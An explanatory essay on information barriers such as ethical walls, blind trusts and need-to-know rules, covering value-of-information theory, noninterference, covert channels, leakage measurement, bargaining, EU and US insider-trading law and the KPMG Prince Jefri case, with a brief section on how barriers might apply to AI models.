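# Information Barriers and Compartmentalization as Alternatives to Not Knowing

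## Why an agent might prefer not to know, and what a barrier offers instead

An information barrier is an arrangement that lets an organization or system hold information while keeping it from some of those who decide or act. A bank advising a company on a secret merger keeps the plan from its own share traders. A prosecutor's office has outside staff read a suspect's seized letters first, so that the lawyers arguing the case never see his correspondence with his solicitor. People build such barriers because ignorance sometimes has advantages, but destroying the information, or never collecting it, would mean giving up too much.

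It is puzzling that ignorance could have advantages, because someone who learns a fact can seemingly still act as he would have without it. Learning a free fact should therefore, at worst, make no difference. This is a theorem for an ideal agent deciding alone. When people do better without knowledge, one of the theorem's conditions has usually failed.

### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected outcome from learning something before deciding. The expected outcome is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *The Principle of Total Evidence*, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2024) imagines a traveller in a sunny region who must decide today whether to pack an umbrella for tomorrow, when the chance of rain is 20%. Packing it scores 3 points if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home scores 0 either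 way. Packing it therefore has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the traveller should leave it at home.

The traveller could instead check a barometer before deciding. If it has fallen, the chance of rain is 95%, and packing the umbrella is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8 points. If it has not fallen, the chance is 15% and packing is worth −0.4, so the traveller leaves the umbrella at home, as before. For these figures to be consistent, the barometer must fall on one day in sixteen. On the other fifteen days, the reading does not change the decision and does no harm. A traveller who checks can therefore expect 2.8 ÷ 16 = 0.175 points, against 0 for one who does not, and this difference is the value of the reading.

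The British statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note of 1967 that for an ideal agent this value can never be negative, provided the information is free. He was not the first to get there. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and mentions an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey with a similar result. In symbols, let the agent choose among acts j, let H₁, H₂ and so on be the possible states of the world, let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j in state i, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of looking. Choosing without looking yields

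maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

and looking first yields

Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

The expression for looking is always at least as large as the one for not looking. An agent who looks can pick the best act for each result, even if that is the same act every time, while an agent who does not look must pick one act for all possible results. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize its citizens' total net income. If the government can set a different tax regime for each state, it does at least as well as under any uniform regime, since it could still apply the uniform one everywhere. Looking is strictly better whenever some possible result would change the agent's choice.

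All this holds only in expectation. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so he plans to stay in. Then he learns, truly, that it is not raining. Going out now averages 10, so he goes out, but it is windy and he gets 6 instead of the 8 he would have got by staying in. Asking whether it was raining was still a good choice, because it raised his expected result from 8 to about 9.3. The risk of being misled by true information therefore does not, by itself, give an ideal agent a reason to avoid it.

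### Where the theorem stops

Good's proof rests on several assumptions. Getting the information must take no money or time and close off no opportunities. The information must be true, and exactly one of the possible answers must be right in any situation. The agent must revise its beliefs by the rules of probability and then take the act with the highest expected utility. Finally, as Ahmed and Salow stress, looking must not affect anything on which the success of the agent's choices depends, such as whether it rains in the traveller's case.

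An agent might prefer not to know something because other people react to what they think the agent knows. Suppose a shop assistant could learn the code to the safe. If nobody else reacted, knowing the code could only help him. But a robber who believes the assistant knows the code has much more reason to threaten him than one who believes he doesn't. This is why some shops put up a notice that staff cannot open the safe. The notice matters as much as the ignorance, because a robber who is unaware that the assistant doesn't know the code will threaten him anyway.

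Game theorists have found the same pattern in more abstract settings. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains it in terms of act-state independence, the condition that an agent's acts do not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. This condition can fail in games, and extra information can then lower expected utility. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) give the example of a game in which moving first is an advantage. The second player is worse off for being able to see the first player's move, because the first player can move aggressively and count on the second to see it and give way. People seem to understand this without training. For *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, experimenters paired participants, presented two games, and let each participant choose whether to learn, for free,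 which one they were playing. The other player was told about the choice before play began, which is as essential to the design as the notice is to the shop. Participants recognized that turning the information down could make their partner more cooperative.

A stranger case involves no threat. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz (2021) imagines a choice between a black box and a white box, with the option of first checking whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she foresaw a check, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white; if she foresaw none, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. Someone who thinks the two predictions equally likely, and who does not check, takes the white box and can expect $1. If he does check, he becomes confident that she foresaw it, takes the black box, and can expect only 50 cents by the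 odds he gave at the start. Whatever the weather, he does worse because checking tells him that he is someone who checks. Schurz rejects such cases, arguing that advice about what to choose presupposes a free choice, so there is nothing to advise on if a past event fixes the choice. That may be right, but the shop assistant's trouble does not require a reliable predictor, because a robber with a hunch is enough to cause it.

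An agent may also handle information badly. A teacher who sees the pupil's name on an essay is a little kinder to a favourite without noticing, whereas an ideal marker would give the name whatever weight it deserved, quite possibly none, and would lose nothing by seeing it. Ahmed and Salow credit the economist John Geanakoplos with showing in 1989 that Good's result fails for agents who take signals at face value, forget, indulge in wishful thinking or cling to old beliefs. Lack of self-control has a similar effect. *Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* distinguishes people who would rather not know something, because knowing would reduce their enjoyment of something else, from people who would rather not use the knowledge.

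Schurz objects to the covered name, or at least to a similar practice in hiring. Suppose a woodworking factory wants someone strong, and men are on average stronger than women. The factory could withhold each applicant's sex from the recruiter. Schurz thinks it should instead give the recruiter more information, by measuring strength and whatever else bears directly on the job. Once the recruiter has those measurements, he learns nothing further from the applicant's sex. The argument is good where direct measurements exist and the recruiter weighs them correctly, but Schurz stipulates that the recruiter is well calibrated, and the teacher is not. He also grants that when the direct evidence is thin, using the applicant's sex raises the average quality of the people hired but is unfair to some applicants.

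Even a flawless reasoner may end up worse off after receiving imprecise information. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with an unmarked face and a single hand that can point in any of sixty directions. If the hand points at 53, a glance establishes only that it is somewhere from 52 to 54. Two of those three positions are even, so the glance favours "even" when the truth is "odd", and the reverse happens when the hand points at an even number. Suppose someone can buy bets for 60 cents each that pay $1 on odd or on even. Before looking, neither is worth the price, but after looking he will buy the losing one every time. The example depends on the disputed claim that a person can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence he has received. Philosophers who deny this can maintain that Good's theorem holds here.

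In all these cases the knower ends up worse off, but many real barriers exist to protect someone else. Schurz gives the example of instructions for building a small bomb. Giving them to any one person never lowers that person's own expected utility, yet giving them to everybody could be a disaster for the group, because a few people will use them against the rest. Similarly, the bank's traders would be glad to hear about the merger, but keeping it from them protects the client and the investors they trade with.

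### Holding information without acting on it

Good's note already contained the idea on which barriers depend. A critic could object that his proof covers only the gathering of new evidence and leaves open whether an agent must use the evidence it already has. Torsell reports Good's answer that evidence in hand is like a record, and that consulting the record is another observation. An organization can therefore hold a record without using it in a decision. Ahmed and Salow reach a similar view. They advise making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and they think looking is worthwhile only when it is a way of doing that. Ignorance prevents all of an agent's acts from depending on the answer, while a barrier prevents only some of them from doing so. For example, the bank's advice to its client still depends on the merger, but its traders' orders do not.

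Schwarz, adapting an example from Bradley and Steele, gives an everyday case of why this is useful. A reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and could read a plot summary of the novel first. She rationally declines, because the summary would reveal the villain and spoil the book. But a friend who has read the novel can tell her whether it is good without naming the villain. She keeps the suspense, even though she and her friend together know everything in the summary.

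That differs from three other things she might do. She could refuse to learn the information, but then she would lose its good uses along with the bad. She could read the summary and hope to forget it, but a conclusion can outlast the memory of the fact behind it, so she may still suspect the doctor without recalling why. Or she could promise herself not to think about the villain while she reads, but the same person would still have the knowledge and do the reading, so this relies on her being able to ignore what she knows.

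*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers a cautious agent that is unsure of the probabilities themselves and judges each plan by its worst expected result across all the probabilities it takes seriously. Free information can lower the result this agent can guarantee itself if it has to act on what it learns, but not if it can always fall back on a plan that disregards the information. A trader who has heard about a merger and cannot put it out of his mind resembles the agent with no fallback, even if he has promised to ignore it. Keeping the news from him restores his ability to trade without being influenced by it.

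Whether a barrier manages this depends on whether it leaks. A barrier leaks when the protected information influences the decisions of someone who shouldn't have it, even if nobody passed it on deliberately. If the friend's face falls each time the reader mentions the doctor, the barrier has leaked, although the friend has said nothing.

Institutions use several kinds of barriers. An ethical wall separates people or departments within one firm, so that, for example, lawyers acting for one client cannot see their colleagues' files on a rival. In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages a person's assets, often a politician's, without telling the owner what the trust holds. In a filter team, government staff outside a prosecution sort seized material so that the prosecutors do not see anything the law protects from them as privileged, such as a suspect's letters to his lawyer. Under a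 need-to-know rule, which intelligence services apply, a person with a security clearance can see a secret only if a specific task requires it.

### What an AI model knows and what it is shown

Each of these arrangements gives the information to one person and the decision to another. An AI model has no obvious place to make that division, and it can have information in two quite different ways.

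The models behind today's chatbots store information in their weights, usually billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to make the model better at predicting text. What a model learned about chemistry, for example, is spread across weights that also serve other purposes, so an engineer generally can't remove a fact by deleting it from one place.

The model also works from material it is shown, such as the user's question, the developer's instructions, an attached contract, or web search results. This material affects the answer but ordinarily doesn't change the weights. The weights are something like a lawyer's education, and the material is like the papers on her desk. A firm can keep papers off her desk more easily than it can remove part of her education.

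Human information barriers carry over fairly directly to material shown to a model. A developer can give a merger plan to one copy of the model and withhold it from another. These barriers do not carry over to knowledge in the weights, because every copy has the same weights, so any separation would have to be inside the model. It is also unclear whether an advanced AI would want such a separation, since knowledge is useful for nearly any goal.

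A bank, court or minister deciding whether to trust a barrier needs to consider when it would provide each benefit of ignorance, and what drawbacks the separation has. The same comparison applies to an AI, though it is also unclear where the barrier could be, and whether a single mind or machine can contain one.

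## Deciding whether a barrier can replace ignorance

Anyone planning a barrier should first identify the benefit that ignorance would bring and who must be ignorant to produce it. A barrier in the wrong place can be worse than none. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a catalogue of ways true information can do harm, considers genetic testing in a country with private health insurance. If customers can learn their own risks but the law keeps the results from insurers, the customers at highest risk buy the most cover. Insurers then raise premiums, healthier customers leave, and in an extreme case the market collapses. Bostrom thinks buyers and sellers might both do better if neither had the results. A barrier that keeps the results only from insurers does not bring that benefit, which depends on both sides being ignorant.

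The benefits of ignorance fall roughly into five kinds, though a single arrangement may aim at several.

| Benefit of ignorance | Who must lack the knowledge | Is separating the knower from the actor enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No misuse of the information, and no suspicion of misuse | Anyone who could exploit it, such as a bank's traders | It prevents misuse if the barrier does not leak. It prevents suspicion only if outsiders believe that. |
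| Unbiased judgment | The person judging, such as a teacher marking essays | Yes, if nothing else gives the information away. |
| A credible bargaining position | The negotiator, and anyone the negotiator can consult during the talks | Only if the other side believes in the separation and cannot get round it. |
| Nothing to extract by coercion or theft | Everyone an attacker can reach (and they must hold no record of it) | No. The knower and the records are still there to attack. |
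| Protection of the knower's own motivation or peace of mind | The person whom the knowledge would harm | Only if someone else can hold the information instead. |

Unbiased judgment is the easiest benefit of ignorance to get from a barrier. If a school secretary covers the names on the essays, the teacher marks them fairly whether or not anyone outside the school knows the names were covered.

Coercion is much harder to deal with. If the shop's manager keeps the safe code at home, a robber gains nothing by threatening the assistant, but he can still go to the manager's house. Splitting the code between two people forces him to reach both. Only a time lock that nobody can open early leaves him with nobody to threaten for access. Bostrom gives the example of Stalin's wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, who died in 1932, apparently by suicide, though officials blamed appendicitis. The people who had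 discovered her body and knew the real cause were in grave danger. Relieving them of every official duty would not have made them safer, because the danger came from what they knew.

A barrier can protect a person's peace of mind only if it is in place before they learn the information. A patient who would rather not know a test result can leave it with her doctor, who uses it to choose her treatment. Once she has read it, letting the doctor make all her decisions will not restore her calm.

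### Behaviour that would be the same whatever the secret was

Where separation could be enough, the next question is what would count as success. Computer scientists have a strict standard, which Goguen and Meseguer called noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Goguen and Meseguer intended the idea to cover both computers and organizations that work entirely by hand, so it can apply to a bank.

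Their definition treats the system as a machine with a current state. Users give commands that change the state, and each user sees an output that depends on it. Take any sequence of commands, w, with each command labelled by the user who gave it. Now delete every command that came from group G and run the shortened sequence, p(w), from the same starting state. Group G does not interfere with user u if, for every possible w,

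what u sees after w = what u sees after p(w).

For the bank, G is the merger team and u is a trader. Everything that reaches the trader must be exactly as it would have been if the merger team had done nothing. If the team creates a file about the deal, a trader who searches for it must be told that no such file exists, because a message refusing him access would reveal that there was something to hide.

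*On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* has a version closer to what the builder of a barrier wants to know. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) defines a program M as noninterferent if, for any two secrets h and h′ and any public input ℓ,

M(h, ℓ) = M(h′, ℓ).

For a trader, this means his orders would be the same whether the client was planning to buy Company A, Company B or nothing. He can still respond to public news, which is part of ℓ. A trader who had already decided to buy shares in Company A may meet the standard even if he buys them the day before the bid. But he fails it if he cancels an order because he has heard about the bid, even though his records show no trade.

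Noninterference can apply in only one direction. The merger team can watch market prices without breaching it, as long as the traders see no effect of the team's work. Goguen and Meseguer also allow for policies under which two groups communicate only through one stated channel. The friend who has read the crime novel is such a channel, since she passes on her verdict on the book but not the villain's name.

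Most useful barriers need some such exception. Even a login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals that the guess was wrong. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) claims that most real systems cannot achieve noninterference, because they always leak something. Builders who claim noninterference may also mean different things by it. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the specifications of a range of formally verified systems, meaning software mathematically proved to meet its specification. They found distinct versions of noninterference, often with small variations that made the security implications harder to work out. A buyer told that a system has noninterference should therefore ask which flows of information it still permits.

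The 1982 definition also leaves out two things that matter in an office: what users learn outside the modelled system, such as over lunch, and forbidden facts they infer from permitted ones. Suppose the bank lets everyone see travel bookings, and a trader notices that four members of the merger team are flying to a small town with one large employer. The trader can guess who the client is talking to, even though nobody has broken the bank's policy.

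### Channels nobody meant to open

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examines how a program can leak confidential information. In Lampson's example, a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Some ways of leaking the data are obvious, such as saving it in a file for the owner to collect or sending the owner a message.

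Less obviously, the program could encode data in the bill that the owner has to receive, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. Lampson thought that restricting the bill's form could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, but that reducing it to zero would take much more drastic measures.

A confined program can also send data out through file locks. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The confined program opens the file for reading to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. The owner's program then tries to write to the file, and receives a 1 if the system refuses or a 0 if the write succeeds. Two more files, used in the same way, synchronize the sender and receiver. The confined program can send a message of any length this way without writing any data.

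Lampson used the term covert channel for a route that nobody intended to carry information. In his example, the confined program varies the load on the computer by alternating between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and a second program detects the changes in the machine's performance. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but coding techniques can get a message through reliably as long as the effect on performance is not zero.

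People leave similar traces unintentionally. A trader may notice that a merger team has ordered dinner every night for a week, or that it has suddenly stopped answering routine questions about one company.

The surest remedy would be total isolation, in which the confined program uses no other program, but Lampson judged this quite impractical. He also required the program to remember nothing from one use to the next. Many programs can easily meet that requirement, but a banker who moves from the merger team to the trading desk can't forget the merger work.

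His more practical proposal, masking, lets the customer decide what goes into each channel. For example, the customer fixes the amount of the bill in advance, and the program's owner can take the job or refuse it. For the covert channels, the operating system has to make the load match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. An office could do something similar by answering every routine question at five o'clock, whether or not a deal is under way.

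Since this can be expensive, Lampson suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage might just limit how much each covert channel can carry. Whether that helps depends on the size of the secret. A few bits a day would be almost useless to a thief who wants ten thousand client records, but a single bit is enough to tell a trader whether there will be a bid for Company A.

In his paper, Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel through which a system of even moderate complexity might leak information. He also pointed out that customers can complain about wrong answers from a program that does its job badly, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a barrier works, unless someone has looked for leaks in a way that would have found them.

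### How much of the secret reaches the action

If some leakage is unavoidable, it helps to be able to measure it. The usual measure, as *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (2019) explains, is the mutual information between the secret and the output an observer sees. For a barrier, the relevant output is what the actor does. With X for the secret and Y for the action, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))],

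summed over all combinations of secret and action. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, so that seeing the action would tell an observer nothing about the secret. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* connects this to the strict standard: provided that every combination of secret and public input has some chance of occurring, a program's measured leakage is zero if and only if the program is noninterferent.

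A leak that is small in bits can still do a lot of damage. Suppose a client is about to make a bid in half of all weeks, and a trader buys the target's shares in 60% of those weeks and in 40% of the others. The mutual information between his purchases and the bids is only about 0.03 bits, out of a possible 1. Yet he buys 50% more often when a bid is coming, which could be very profitable.

A secret and a trader's actions can also be statistically dependent without a leak. A fall in a company's share price may attract both a bidder and a trader who has heard nothing about the bid. An investigator therefore has to compare occasions on which the public information was the same. The trader may even influence the secret, if the trader's orders move the price and so affect the client's decision to bid. *Formal approaches to information hiding* credits Massey with distinguishing, in 1990, causality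 from statistical dependence in systems with this kind of feedback. On that approach, only part of the correlation between the secret and the trader's actions counts as leakage.

Mutual information is an average over everything that might happen. For a single incident, the gain in the actor's certainty can be a misleading measure, because useful information can leave him less certain. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) shows this with a small program, but the same figures fit a trader who thinks there is a 7/8 chance of no deal and a 1/16 chance each of bids for Company A and Company B. He then overhears that there is a deal. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, rises from about 0.67 bits to 1 bit, because he was nearly sure before and now thinks the two companies equally likely. Measured this way,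 the leak is negative, although he has learned something he could trade on.

Soares and colleagues trace the mistake to using the observer's belief both to predict what he will do and to judge how well he will do. They propose judging his old and new beliefs against the same baseline, the best available account of what is true on this occasion. Before he overheard anything, the trader would have bet on there being no deal and been wrong. Now he can pick one of the companies and be right half the time, so the incident counts as a leak after all.

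### How leaky a barrier can be and still be worth having

None of these measures settles how much leakage is acceptable, since that depends on what the information is worth and what exposure would cost. The figures that follow are an illustration. An organization could gain 10 from having some information, but would lose 15 if the wrong people learned it. If it stays ignorant, it gets 0. If it lets everyone see the information, it gets 10 − 15 = −5. A barrier costs 1 to run and leaks with probability q, so its expected value is

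10 − 1 − 15q = 9 − 15q.

The barrier beats ignorance whenever q is below 0.6, so with these figures even a barrier that fails half the time is worth having. If the loss from exposure is 100 instead, the barrier is worth 9 − 100q, and q has to be below 0.09. In general, if the information is worth V, the barrier costs C and exposure causes a loss of L, the barrier beats ignorance when q < (V − C) / L.

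Once an organization has the information, it can easily forget to compare the barrier with ignorance. In the first case, the barrier is better than open access whenever 9 − 15q is greater than −5, which means any q below about 0.93. A barrier that leaks 80% of the time is therefore better than none, and its managers can truthfully report that it has reduced the harm, but the organization would still have done better never to collect the information.

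The probability q also has to cover as long as the secret matters. A 2% chance of a leak each month compounds to about 38% over two years, which would be acceptable if the harm from exposure were 15 but far too high if it were 100.

Counting known leaks will usually underestimate the true rate because, as Lampson argued, most leakage leaves no trace. If an organization knows of leaks in 5% of its projects but detects only a third of them, the true rate is 15%, above the 9% limit. Banks at least have trading records that researchers can search for unreported leaks.

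The barrier may also make the information less useful. If the people allowed to see it can't consult the colleagues who understand it best, it may be worth 6 to them instead of 10. The barrier is then worth 5 − 15q, which is positive only if q is below a third.

### When outsiders have to believe in the barrier

The break-even rule treats the benefit of a tight barrier as certain, but in bargaining the barrier helps only if the other side believes it is tight. Suppose a seller would accept any price of 60 or more, and the buyer knows this. The item is worth between 60 and 120 to the buyer, with every value equally likely, and only the buyer knows the exact figure. The buyer makes one offer, which the seller can accept or reject. If the seller negotiates in person, the buyer offers 60 and the seller gains nothing.

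Now the seller sends a delegate who knows only that he must not sell below 90, and who cannot call back for new instructions. A buyer who believes this will offer 90 if the item is worth at least that much to him, which happens half the time. The seller then gains 30, so her average gain is 15 instead of 0. With a floor of f, her average gain is (f − 60)(120 − f) / 60, which is highest at f = 90.

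But the sale falls through whenever the item is worth between 60 and 90 to the buyer, even though both sides could have gained from it. The buyer's expected gain drops from 30 to 7.5, and the two sides' combined expected gain drops from 30 to 22.5.

The delegate's ignorance would not be enough if he were free to lower the price. If he knows the range of the buyer's values and assumes that the seller chose the best floor, he can work back from the floor of 90 to the seller's true minimum of 60. A seller whose true minimum was 80 would have told him 100. By the strict standard, then, the instruction leaks the minimum. This does no harm here because the delegate has no authority to go lower and no way to ask for it.

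If the buyer suspects that the delegate has a phone in his pocket, he will offer 60, the delegate will refuse, and nobody will gain anything. If the buyer believes in the barrier with probability b, the seller's expected gain is only 15b. If she could have gained 5 by negotiating in person, the delegate is worth sending only if b is above one third. A buyer who wrongly believed in the barrier would also offer 90, so in this example the seller's gain comes entirely from what the buyer believes. But a real barrier has the advantage that it can pass an inspection. The seller can show the buyer the delegate's contract and let him check for phones. An AI would need to offer some equivalent check to outsiders who cannot see inside it.

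In Bostrom's more violent version, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer judge when to swerve, so a rational opponent gives way, provided he sees the blindfold.

Suspicion of misuse can remain even when a barrier works. A bank's barrier may keep every trader ignorant of every merger, but investors who cannot check it may still refuse to deal with the bank.

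Publicizing a barrier can encourage the theft it is meant to prevent. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which he considers rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An organization that puts up a barrier only when it has a secret invites the same conclusion. If it keeps the barrier up all the time, outsiders can inspect it without learning whether it is currently protecting a secret.

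## Building a barrier inside a bank or professional firm

A bank that both advises on mergers and trades shares has a legal problem even if its traders never hear about the mergers. The law generally treats a firm as knowing what its employees learn in their work. If the merger team knows about a coming bid for Company A and the traders buy Company A's shares, the bank appears to have traded on inside information. An ethical wall can prevent the merger team's knowledge from being attributed to the bank, but only if the bank can show that the wall is good enough.

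The lawyer Poser (1988) pointed out in *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?* that a wall can stop people in one department from misusing what another department knows, and can also give the firm a defence in court. A firm might get the defence without stopping the misuse. Poser thought the evidence that walls held back information was too weak to justify a legal defence, and he suspected that some firms used the wall as a convenient fiction to avoid liability. Legislators have since extended the defence anyway, with conditions.

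### What the law offers in return for a wall

Article 9 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation, as amended up to December 2024, sets out the European conditions (EUR-Lex, 2024). Under Article 9, a firm's possession of inside information does not by itself show that the firm used it in a trade, provided the firm had "adequate and effective" internal arrangements. These must ensure that neither the person who decided on the trade nor anyone who may have influenced the decision had the information. The firm must also not have encouraged or otherwise influenced the trader.

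Suppose the head of trading has heard about the bid and tells a trader, without giving a reason, to buy more shares in Company A. The trader knows nothing about the bid, but the bank loses its defence. The order is a derivative use of the information, because the head of trading gave it in response to the bid, even without mentioning the bid. A bank that meets all the conditions can still be liable if the regulator establishes an illegitimate reason for the trade. The United Kingdom has kept the same conditions in its own version of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014).

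The American defence is in Rule 10b5-1, listed in the eCFR as *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*. The rule treats a trade as based on inside information if the person trading was aware of the information at the time. Under paragraph (c)(2), a firm can defend itself by showing that the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information. The firm must also have had "reasonable policies and procedures", suited to its business, to ensure that such individuals would not break the law. These policies may restrict trading in certain shares or keep the individuals from learning the information.

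The American wording is looser. It requires reasonable procedures where the European text requires effective ones, and it does not mention people who merely influence the decision. A court might still conclude that the head of trading, who gave the order, made the investment decision.

Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires every registered broker or dealer to establish, maintain and enforce written policies and procedures reasonably designed, given the nature of its business, to prevent the misuse of inside information. Because this is a duty rather than a defence, a firm can break the law by failing to protect inside information even if nobody misuses it.

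Without such rules, a court could go further and add together what different employees know, under what is called the collective-knowledge doctrine. In 1987 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. If courts applied this doctrine to share trading, a wall could not protect a bank, because they would treat the bank as knowing everything its merger team and its traders knew. American courts disagree about how far the doctrine goes. In 2010 another appeals court refused to let the government prove a contractor's guilty knowledge by pooling what its employees knew.

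### Putting the wall up

The firm first lists, for each confidential matter, the people working on it, the secretaries and system administrators who can see the documents, and every place where copies exist. This keeps the firm from overlooking a way around the barrier. Backups are easy to miss. In 1999, the accountants Robson Rhodes had to seal off their files on a lawsuit, and they were still tracking down off-site backups after deleting the electronic copies from their main systems.

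The map also shows which conflicts a wall cannot prevent. Poser listed sixteen temptations facing a large financial firm. One is for a merger banker to tip off the trading desk, which a wall can make harder. Another is for a stockbroker to trade a customer's account too often to earn commission. A wall does not prevent this because the broker needs no secret information to do it.

The firm then separates staff, premises and systems. Giving the two jobs to different people prevents anyone from using confidential information from one job in the other, and separate systems stop a trader from searching for the merger files. Separate premises guard against accidental leaks. In *David Lee and Co (Lincoln) Ltd v Coward Chance*, a case about the merger of two English law firms, the judge described how people reveal information in casual chatter by mentioning a detail without realizing that it matters.

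Two lists help a bank catch leaks across the wall. Compliance officers, who sit above the wall and can see both sides, keep a watch list of companies about which the bank has inside information. Traders do not see this list and trade as usual, while the officers look for suspicious orders. Traders do see the restricted list, which names the shares they may not trade or recommend. This list can prevent a bad trade even after a leak, but adding a company to it can also give away inside information, because traders will guess that a deal is coming. A bank can reduce this risk by keeping the company only on the watch list until the deal is public, or by restricting enough companies for unrelated reasons that a new name reveals little.

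When the merger team needs help from someone on the other side, such as an analyst who knows Company A's industry, the bank needs a procedure for bringing that person across the wall. A useful model is the EU regulation's rules for market soundings, in which a company or its bank privately asks investors whether they would take part in a possible deal. The bank first decides whether it will have to reveal inside information, and writes down its reasons. To get the protection the rules offer, it must obtain the investor's consent before revealing anything. It must also warn the investor to keep the information confidential, and not to use it to trade or to cancel an order already placed. The bank records what it told the investor and when, and keeps the record for at least five years. Once the information is no longer inside information, the bank must tell the investor so, unless the news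 has been announced publicly.

A compliance officer can take the analyst through much the same steps, so that the bank knows who its insiders are and can monitor their trades and conversations. But the analyst's readers may still suspect a deal if his monthly note on Company A stops.

The firm should also log who opens each file, which requires a separate login for each person. Logging discourages snooping, though it doesn't block access, and it lets an investigator compare what the traders read with what they bought.

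A bank can reduce the incentive to get round the barrier by paying staff according to the results of their own department. A merger banker whose bonus depends on trading profits has a reason to drop hints to traders, and a trader who shares in those profits has a reason to ask for hints. Separating their pay weakens both motives but can't remove them entirely while both own shares in the bank.

Training prevents mistakes by people who would follow the rules if they understood them, and audits find the rules that people have stopped following. Robson Rhodes eventually agreed that the clients whose secrets it held could send an independent auditor to inspect its computers. The firm would pay for the inspection if the auditor found that it had broken its promises, and the clients would pay otherwise.

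### Why KPMG's wall failed

KPMG took many of these precautions and still lost the leading English case on ethical walls, *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998). The House of Lords had to decide whether the accountants could work against Prince Jefri after recently investigating his finances on his behalf.

Prince Jefri, the Sultan of Brunei's youngest brother, had chaired the Brunei Investment Agency, which managed the government's reserves. KPMG had audited the agency's core funds since 1983. Between 1996 and 1998, KPMG's forensic accountants, who investigate facts for use in court, also helped the prince with a major lawsuit, in work they called Project Lucy. They interviewed witnesses, prepared ideas for cross-examination, and learned what the prince owned, where it was and which companies he used to hold it. In total, 168 KPMG staff worked for him, for about £4.6 million.

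Then the prince fell out of favour. KPMG stopped working for him in May 1998, and in July the agency asked the firm to trace large sums that had left the agency's funds while he was chairman. KPMG called this work Project Gemma. Its partners decided that there was no conflict of interest, because the prince was no longer a client, but that they would need a barrier to protect his information. They did not tell him about the project or ask for his consent.

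KPMG barred anyone who held confidential information from Project Lucy from working on Project Gemma. Most of the work on Project Gemma took place in Brunei, and the London staff used a room with restricted access in a different building from the forensic department. The project had its own file servers. KPMG's solicitors held the papers from Project Lucy, and KPMG had deleted the electronic files from its servers. The solicitors interviewed all of the roughly 50 people on Project Gemma, who swore that they had no confidential information about the prince. Eleven of them had worked for him before, though KPMG maintained that none of the 11 knew anything confidential. The solicitors also contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince, all of whom said that they had not discussed confidential matters outside the team. The solicitors could not find another 23, who had left KPMG.

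ICAEW's *Prince Jefri Bolkiah* records that the High Court ordered KPMG to stop work in September and that the Court of Appeal reversed the order in October. The House of Lords stopped the work again in November but let KPMG continue as the agency's auditor.

Lord Millett gave the main reasons, and the High Court quotes the central passages in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999). A former client has to show that the firm holds his confidential information and proposes to act for someone with opposing interests in a matter where the information may be relevant. The firm then has to show that there is no risk of the information reaching the people doing the new work. A risk counts if it is real, rather than fanciful or theoretical, even if it is small. Lord Millett borrowed a Canadian test that required a firm to take "all reasonable measures", and replaced "all reasonable" with "effective".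 A firm that takes every reasonable measure will therefore still lose if a real risk remains.

KPMG had argued that the court should weigh a low risk of disclosure against the interests of the firm and its new client. That resembles the break-even rule for leaky barriers, which assumes that whoever gains from the barrier also bears the loss if it leaks. Here KPMG and the agency stood to gain, but a leak would harm the prince, who had not agreed to the risk. Lord Hope gave another reason for strictness, similar to Lampson's point that leaks seldom leave a trace. After a disclosure, the client may find it very hard to prove how the information got out or who passed it on, so the court has to judge the precautions in advance.

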